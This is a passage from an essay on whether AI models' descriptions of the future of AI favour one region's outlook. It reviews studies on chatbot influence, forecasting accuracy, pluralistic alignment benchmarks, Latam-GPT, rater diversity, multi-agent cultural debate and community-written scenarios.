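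The changes tended to go in the same direction as in earlier deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen citizens discuss a subject using balanced information and question experts. Hewitt and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' influence is broadly beneficial. People's opinions also spread out slightly, though not significantly more than in the control group, which counts against the idea that talking to a chatbot always makes opinions more alike. However, the six models, including China's DeepSeek, had similar effects overall, so switching to another company's chatbot may not expose people to a different influence.

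None of these studies measured beliefs about AI's future. *IssueBench* (2025) says that a model with a negative slant on AI regulation "could plausibly sway" public opinion, which is a reasonable guess but not a finding. Such beliefs can change. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, among people at a Harvard event who knew little about the subject, 60% saw a higher risk afterward and nobody saw a lower one, though they had listened to people rather than a chatbot.

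A direct experiment would be fairly simple. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants answered questions about AI before and after reading a packet of texts. One group's texts were articles about severe risks to society. Researchers could replace those articles with chatbots' default answers about 2050, give other groups futures written by Kenyan or Indian writers, and ask everyone a month later which futures they considered likely, desirable or possible.

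### Accuracy and representation

A forecast of AI's effects should be accurate, and it doesn't have to represent each region's opinion any more than a weather forecast does. But that doesn't show that models' forecasts are accurate, and relying on a narrow set of sources can make them less so. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that current forecasting of AGI depends heavily on a few methods and disciplines. It advises the US government to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around a single estimate. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) warns that AI forecasts may miss the turning points that matter most, though it also gives reasons to expect models to outperform people. Forecasters should consult writers in Lagos or Chengdu for the useful things they may know, rather than to give every region a place in the forecast.

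The dominant view may also be common because it has better evidence behind it. English-language writers who expected AI to become very capable have been closer to the truth than many who dismissed the idea, and a model shouldn't treat the two views as equally likely for the sake of balance. But training rewards what is common in the text and what raters prefer, whether or not the evidence supports it. Writers who were right about how capable AI will become could also still be wrong about who will own it.

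### Other views and other media

Users can ask for other views, and naming a country or tradition often helps, but they have to know that there are other views to ask for. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, studied 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from 2024. Schoolwork was the most common use in two-thirds of countries and was especially common in poorer ones. People in many Asian and African countries also used English more than their countries' languages would suggest, particularly where models handled the local languages badly. A pupil in Ghana who asks in English for help with an essay on AI's future will probably get the default answer, and she may not suspect that it leaves anything out. People using autocomplete can't ask for other views. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, participants could only accept a suggestion,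 reject it or keep typing.

People got ideas about AI from films and news long before chatbots existed, and they still do. The students in Budapest mostly mentioned Western films, so one region's futures already dominated their imaginations. It therefore matters how much models add to this influence. Fazelpour and Magnani give three reasons to think AI's influence differs from that of older media: AI adapts to each user in private, affects the work of people who make other media, and comes from a few companies.

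Private conversation can weaken a chatbot's influence as well as strengthen it, because users can argue with a chatbot but not with a film. The film industry is also fairly concentrated. AI's effect on other media is the most convincing of these reasons. If scriptwriters, journalists and advertisers all use the same models, their work could become more alike, and even people who never use a chatbot would have fewer futures to choose from.

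### A probable future: call centres in Kenya

The question "Will Kenya have fewer call-centre jobs in 2035 than it has today?" has a right answer, and a model should try to find it. Kenyan sources would help because they may contain facts that American writing lacks, such as what the work costs, who the clients are and how well AI handles the way Kenyans speak. Mhlambi's account of personhood would help people judge how much losing those jobs matters, but it wouldn't change the answer.

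Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the predicted probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model that learned mainly from American writing gives each of ten possible job losses a probability of 80%. If only five happen, it scores 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving each one 50%. If eight happen, it scores 0.16, and the origin of its ideas is no reason to prefer a more representative forecast that scored worse.

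The forecast could still affect the result. If Kenya's government read "80%" and stopped training call-centre workers, foreign clients might leave sooner, and the forecast would look accurate partly because it had influenced the outcome. A more useful answer would give one probability if the government keeps training workers and another if it stops. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends conditional questions of this kind, which make it easier to see what people can still change.

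### A preferable future: growing old with AI

"What would a good old age look like in 2050, with AI?" is a different kind of question. A model might describe longer lives, robot carers and sensors that call a doctor after a fall. Facts matter here too, such as whether a robot prevents falls, but people could agree on every fact and still want different things. One woman might welcome a robot because she doesn't want to depend on her children. Another might feel abandoned if her son left her care to a machine, as the Confucian critics fear. A third might be happy with the arrangement in Xia Jia's "Tongtong's Summer", where a person operates the robot remotely.

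Neither accuracy nor majority opinion can justify a model's choice among these futures. Even if most people worldwide favoured robot carers, that wouldn't make them right for a family that doesn't want one. So it matters here if nearly every answer describes the same kind of old age. Someone who has already cared for a parent may disagree with the model, but a 15-year-old writing a school essay is more likely to accept its picture. A health ministry that asks a model for three scenarios might get three that all rely on robots, and never consider paying relatives to provide the care.

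## How could models present several traditions fairly?

The cheapest way to include several traditions in a model's answers is to ask it for several answers that reflect different values. On everyday questions, this works much better than repeating the same question. Training on regional text and hiring raters in more countries may also help, but they cost more. None of these methods can determine which traditions should be included, and nobody appears to have tested them on questions about AI's future.

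### Three kinds of pluralism

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to serve people whose values and outlooks differ. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model can be pluralistic.

| Kind | What the model does | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Covers the range of reasonable answers | Its response contains every reasonable answer |
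| Steerable | Adopts an outlook the user asks for | Its response follows from that outlook |
| Distributional | Matches a chosen population | The probability of each answer equals the share of the population who would give it |

Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of policies that the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Developers may also rule out some answers for reasons such as safety.

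Take the question "What would a good future with AI look like?" An answer that covered the reasonable range might read:

People want different things from AI. Some hope it will make energy, goods and medicine so cheap that nobody has to work. Some want their government to use it on farms and in clinics and schools. Others care most about ownership, and want the countries that supply data, labour and minerals to share in the profits and decisions. Some would welcome machines as companions or even relatives, while others want people to go on caring for each other. Some would limit AI to protect water and land, and some communities would rather not use it at all.

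If the user asked for the outlook of *buen vivir*, a steerable model would describe one future in more depth:

> A town decides how much computing it needs before anyone builds a data centre, and no data centre takes water from farms in a drought. AI helps people look after the river and the forest. They judge the AI by whether the river and forest are healthier and whether neighbours have more time for each other. If the economy stops growing, nobody considers that a failure.

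A distributionally pluralistic model would give each view in proportion to the share of people who hold it. Suppose 50% of people in a country most want AI to help them earn a living, 30% want better clinics and schools, 15% want more free time, and 5% want as little AI as possible. If 100 people asked the model about the future of AI, about 50 would read something like "AI lets anyone with a phone start a business", and about five would read "People keep AI out of most of their lives".

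A pupil who doesn't know that other futures exist would learn most from the answer that covers the range. The *buen vivir* answer is more detailed, but only someone who had heard of *buen vivir* would ask for it. The distributional model would give her one future without mentioning the other three, so it is better suited to simulating surveys. Sorensen and colleagues accept that one model may not be able to meet all three definitions.

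They also found that post-training usually made models' survey answers less like people's. On a scale where 0 means identical, the distance between Google's Gemma 7B and Japanese respondents rose from 0.33 to 0.51. Its distance from American respondents rose almost as much, from 0.36 to 0.52.

A model's answers can become more alike while each one covers a wider range of views. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* argues that post-training appears to reduce variety largely because it removes poor content and combines what used to be several answers into a longer one. If so, people who ask about 2050 could all get much the same answer, but it would be broader than any single answer from the pretrained model.

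### How much of the range models cover

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured Overton pluralism by asking people whether models' answers represented their views. Each of 1,208 Americans answered three of 60 questions about politics, values and everyday life. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how well answers from eight models represented their view, and voted on statements that other participants had written. The researchers used the votes to sort people into groups with similar views. A model counted as covering a group's view if the group's average rating of its answer was at least 4.

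coverage = number of views covered / number of views found

On gun control, for example, people fell into six groups. Supporters of stricter laws made up about 61%, and another 5% held a mixed view. An answer that covered only these two views would score 2/6, or 0.33, although 66% of people held one of them.

The models scored between 0.35 and 0.42, with an average of 0.39. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight models covered it raised the score only to 0.69. The test is demanding, since someone may give a low rating to an answer with one sentence on their view and five on other people's. Nobody wrote an answer designed to cover every view, so it is unclear how high a good writer could score. When the researchers weighted each view by its number of supporters, seven of the eight models scored below a hypothetical answer that satisfied only the largest group, so the models weren't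 simply favouring majorities.

More politically neutral models tended to cover fewer views, but the comparison included only seven models, so the pattern could easily be chance. It is still plausible, because a bland answer in the political centre may seem biased to nobody and yet leave most people's views out. This matters because companies ask their models to be neutral.

Two newer papers examine what affects the range of views a model presents. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training a model to give several perspectives worked better than prompting it to or combining several models. However, the evaluation used automated scoring and didn't measure whether people felt represented. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* finds that models cover fewer views once a user reveals a belief. Someone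 who says she is excited about AI may therefore get a narrower range of futures than if she hadn't said so.

A benchmark can only test for views that its participants hold. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the people who judge which views are reasonable determine whose range of views the benchmark measures. Since Poole-Dayan and colleagues recruited only Americans, a model could get a perfect score on their test without ever mentioning *ujamaa* or Ubuntu.

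### Regional text and regional models

Developers can also train a model on a region's own writing. Latam-GPT, led by Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, aims to stop depictions of Latin America always "looking the same", according to Buenos Aires Times' *Latam-GPT* (2026). The team further trained Meta's Llama 3.1 on regional text, including court decisions from Buenos Aires, Peruvian library records and Colombian school textbooks, as Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* describes. TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026) puts the total at more than 300 billion tokens.

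CENIA released the model in June 2026. *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)*, an independent test in Spanish, compared it with Meta's own assistant version of Llama 3.1 and with a newer, smaller Google model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional facts, 104,847 questions | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 |
| Regional facts, 500 questions reviewed by people | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 |
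| General knowledge and reasoning | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 |
| School mathematics | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 |

Latam-GPT scored about two points higher than Llama on the larger set of regional questions and 16 points lower on general reasoning. The tester suspects that the extra training erased some of what the model had learned earlier, but can't check this because CENIA hasn't released the intermediate version. Gemma's lead on the smaller regional test suggests that better general ability can sometimes make up for less regional training text.

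These questions cover food, geography and public figures, and nobody appears to have asked Latam-GPT to describe 2050. Court decisions and library records probably contain few imagined futures. To change how a model describes life with AI, the developers would also need novels such as *Synco* and *Kentukis*, and records of what residents of Cerrillos said about the data centre.

LatamGPT is cheap by industry standards. *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities* (Rivero, 2026) reports funding of about $300,000 from CENIA and $250,000 from a regional development bank, and says a Chilean university spent $10 million on a computing centre. In October 2026, Microsoft agreed to contribute $250,000 in cloud credits. The project seeks independence from American technology, but it relies on an American model and an American company's cloud.

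Rivero doubts that Latam-GPT can keep any advantage, because large companies could adapt their own models to the region at little cost. He sees more lasting value in the skills and research networks the project builds. *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)* asks whether the region needs its own model or should instead collect data that can improve any model. For imagined futures, collecting data seems the better choice, because models go out of date quickly and most people in the region will probably keep using chatbots from larger companies.

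Models with web search don't always use the local sources they could find, so search may not remove the need for special training. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) tested four models with web search on questions about news events in the region. The models used less local and less diverse news than ordinary search engines did. They were older or small models, so newer systems may do better.

### What raters can choose between

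Hiring raters in more countries helps only if the answers they compare differ enough. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of someone who tells a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that offers comfort from their faith, and others would want a secular one. If none of the answers mentions faith, raters can't choose a religious answer, and the developer doesn't learn from their ratings that some people wanted one.

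The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For 60 everyday requests, people chose between answers written to express different values, such as traditional and secular ones. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models. Almost all of the models' English answers were secular and focused on personal freedom rather than security. These answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

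When the researchers sampled four separate answers from a model, only 15% of the sets included a traditional one. Asking once for "four responses that represent diverse values" raised that figure to 60%, and raised coverage of answers that emphasised economic and physical security from 30% to 53%. The models could already write such answers but rarely did so by default.

Zhang and colleagues also trained models on both kinds of answers. Training on ordinary answers barely moved the models towards a chosen value, but models fine-tuned on deliberately varied answers beat the originals in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. The same AI judge chose the preferred answers and scored the results, so the experiment shows that varied answers make a value easier to learn, but not that people would like the result.

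They used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The raters earned between $28 and $90 an hour. If each comparison took two minutes, wages alone would total about $220,000 to $700,000, similar to the initial funding for Latam-GPT's model. The dataset covers everyday conversations, and they hired no raters in Africa or East Asia.

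Anyone can ask for four answers without training a model, and the only drawback is a longer reply. But unless the prompt specifies how the answers should differ, that is left to the model. Asked about AI's future, it might give the views of an optimist, a pessimist, a regulator and a moderate who all share a Californian outlook. A better prompt would ask for futures that differ on who owns AI, how much growth is enough, who cares for the old, and whether a community can refuse AI. These questions come from the traditions themselves, but the user doesn't need to know any tradition by name to ask them.

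### Debates between invented people

Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, tried to build variety into how a model produces an answer. They told five copies of a model to play a Western, an East Asian, an African, a Middle Eastern and a South Asian person. Each copy answered a question, read the other answers, and revised its own to find common ground. A summary model then combined the results. Each final answer therefore takes 11 model responses instead of one.

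The researchers tested this on 100 questions in English and 100 in Chinese, about subjects such as food, festivals and manners. With GPT-4o in English, eight AI judges rated an average of 57.6% of the debated answers as free of cultural bias, compared with 47.6% of the ordinary ones. When AI judges playing people from different cultures voted instead, the figures were 86% for debated answers and 69% for ordinary ones.

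These figures are uncertain because one judge accepted 99% of GPT-4o's ordinary answers while another accepted 10% of the same answers, and the researchers ran each test only once. The finding about language is more useful. Ordinary answers to Chinese questions leaned towards East Asia in 38% to 48% of cases, so asking in Chinese mostly replaced one slant with another. Debate reduced the share leaning towards East Asia to about 20%.

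Searching for common ground could be harmful when the question is about the future. The instructions told the copies to turn cultural details into general principles. Altman, Qing Yuan and Mhlambi could probably all accept that AI should benefit everyone, but a summary that said only that would leave out their disagreements. A debate about AI's future would be more useful if it ended with a list of the remaining disagreements.

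### Futures written with communities

People can also write the futures themselves. The Austrian writer Robert Jungk helped develop the future workshop, a method in which participants first criticise the present, then imagine a better future without worrying about obstacles, and finally work out how to get there. A workshop on AI in Cerrillos might begin with concerns about water and end with several short scenarios, some of which contradict each other. The Hawaii workshops on Indigenous AI similarly produced stories and guidelines.

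Developers could add such scenarios to a model's training text, let the model look them up in a library when it answers, or use them as a checklist to test what its answers leave out. The community could later withdraw a scenario from a library much more easily than from a trained model.

No study appears to have measured whether community scenarios change a model's answers about AI, but researchers have tried something similar with images. *LIVS* (2025) describes a dataset of community preferences about pictures of public spaces, which the researchers used to adapt a model. About half of the comparisons were neutral. The researchers take this as a sign of persistent local tensions that no single model can resolve, though some people may have seen little difference between the pictures.

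Workshops attract people with time and an interest in technology, as the ones in Hawaii did. Organisers can reduce this problem by paying participants and travelling to them, but a few dozen people will never represent a country. They don't have to if the aim is to discover futures that a survey would miss. Organisers can then use a survey to find out how many other people want those futures.

A more serious objection is that a company could collect a community's stories, profit from them and give nothing back, which would repeat the extraction that many of those stories criticise. The Indigenous guidelines address this by giving the community control over its data.

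### Who decides which traditions count?

One seemingly democratic option is to represent traditions in proportion to how many people hold them, but the result depends on who is counted. Of the Claude users Anthropic interviewed, about 29% were in North America, which has roughly 5% of the world's population, and between 2% and 3% were in sub-Saharan Africa, which has roughly 15%. A model that matched its users would therefore mostly reflect the places where it is already popular. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) adds that inequality shapes the opinions people report, so copying those opinions can reproduce old exclusions.

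Any threshold based on world population also excludes small communities. If a view needed the support of 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, no specifically Hawaiian future could qualify. Supporters of counting can reply that some cutoff is necessary because a model can't list every community's hopes whenever someone asks about 2050.

Even after choosing the groups, developers have to decide how to combine their preferences. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of formulas for this. If n groups give an answer the ratings r₁ to rₙ, its overall score is:

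score = ( (r₁^(1−α) + … + rₙ^(1−α)) / n )^(1/(1−α))

When α = 0, the score is the ordinary average, and when α = 1, it is the geometric mean. As α increases, the least satisfied group gets more weight, until at the extreme only the lowest rating counts. Suppose four groups rate two answers about a good future. Three groups love the first answer and one hates it, while all four find the second fairly good.

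| Answer | Ratings | α = 0 | α = 1 | Lowest rating only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance through growth | 5, 5, 5, 1 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Several futures side by side | 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The first answer ranks higher under the ordinary average, while the second ranks higher under the other two methods. Protecting the least satisfied group could let one group veto an answer that everyone else loves. The formula also works only if a 4 means the same thing to every group, which may not be true across cultures.

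Communities could instead nominate their own traditions, which would fit the Indigenous guidelines better. But a community's most powerful members may choose the version that suits them. Experts or developers could also choose. They would probably know more of the literature, but they are few and often share an outlook. Developers already make this choice when they select training text and raters, so leaving it to them would change little.

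Developers may find it easier to choose which disagreements to include than which traditions. A short answer can't represent 190 countries, but it can include at least two sides of the main disputes about ownership, growth, care and refusal. Developers could find these disputes in open-ended answers from people in many places. *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* proposes a way to map the range of such answers without deciding on groups or opinions in advance. Developers should then publish who they asked, so that others can see who is missing.

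### One outlook per country

Attempts at fairness can easily produce stereotypes. In Tan and colleagues' debates, the African character is a 30-year-old woman in Nairobi who works in public health and values Ubuntu. The East Asian character is a self-disciplined student from Guangzhou who respects his elders, and the Western character values individual rights and rational analysis. None of the characters comes from Latin America. However, removing the characters lowered the share of answers that one judge considered unbiased from 80% to 59%, so at least for questions about dinner, crude variety may be better than none.

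Using one character to represent each region would hide most of the debate about AI. A character from China who accepts change because of Daoism would leave out the gardener in the *Zhuangzi* who is ashamed to use a machine, Zhao Tingyang's fear of superintelligence, and the government's plans for industry. A model could avoid this by giving at least two views from any place it names and attributing them to particular people. "Mhlambi argues that a system can work well and still harm someone's personhood" is more accurate than "Africans believe in Ubuntu", and readers can check it.

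Attributing views to named writers favours people who publish, often in English. A farmer who distrusts an automated ration system may never write an essay about it. Interviews and community scenarios can supply some of these unpublished views, and a model can attribute them to a specific group, such as "ration-card holders in Telangana", instead of to India.

### Futures that deny people's rights

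A wider range will include futures that some people would find intolerable. A government might want AI to enforce religious dress, or a family might want it to keep their daughter away from a boy of another caste. Sorensen and colleagues allow developers to exclude some outlooks, which protects users from a model that recommends oppression. The best argument against a complete ban on describing such futures is that some governments are already building these systems, so a model that leaves them out when someone asks which futures people are pursuing gives a false picture of the world.

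People within a culture disagree about rights, which complicates the argument some make that outsiders have no business judging another culture's future and that human rights are themselves a Western standard. For example, Iranian schoolgirls protested against compulsory hijab in 2022. If a model's answer presents the state's rules as simply Iranian, it favors the state over those protesters.

A model can describe a future without recommending it. If someone asks what a government or movement wants, the answer should include any oppressive parts, who would lose which rights, and who objects. If someone asks what a good future would look like, the model doesn't have to offer an oppressive one. A purely distributional model can't make this distinction, because it recommends each future as often as the population does, including the oppressive ones.

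Some cases are still difficult, such as the language penalties in "Dreams of Kuanoʻo", which protect a culture that outsiders once pushed aside. A fair description would explain the reason for the policy and how it disadvantages people who don't speak Hawaiian.

### Disagreement without false balance

Listing six futures side by side can suggest that they are equally likely or popular. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a model should state how much support or certainty each answer has, though they note that models at the time did this badly. A model should also report evidence and popularity separately, because a future's popularity is a sign of what people want but not of what will happen.

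Popularity figures may lead readers to take the most common wish for the correct one. Leaving the figures out is worse if it makes a view held by 2% of people seem as common as one held by 60%. A model can reduce the problem by reporting where a view matters as well as how many people hold it. For most open questions about the future, nobody has collected such figures, so the model should state that the level of support is unknown.

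Asked whether AI will make African countries rich, a model could answer in two parts:

> Very few economies have ever grown by anything like 20% a year for ten years, so that forecast warrants caution. Whether African countries should aim for China's level of income is a different question. Many people want the comfort that money brings. Some critics care more about who owns the systems and the minerals, and others reject the idea that every country should follow the same path. It isn't clear how many people hold each view.
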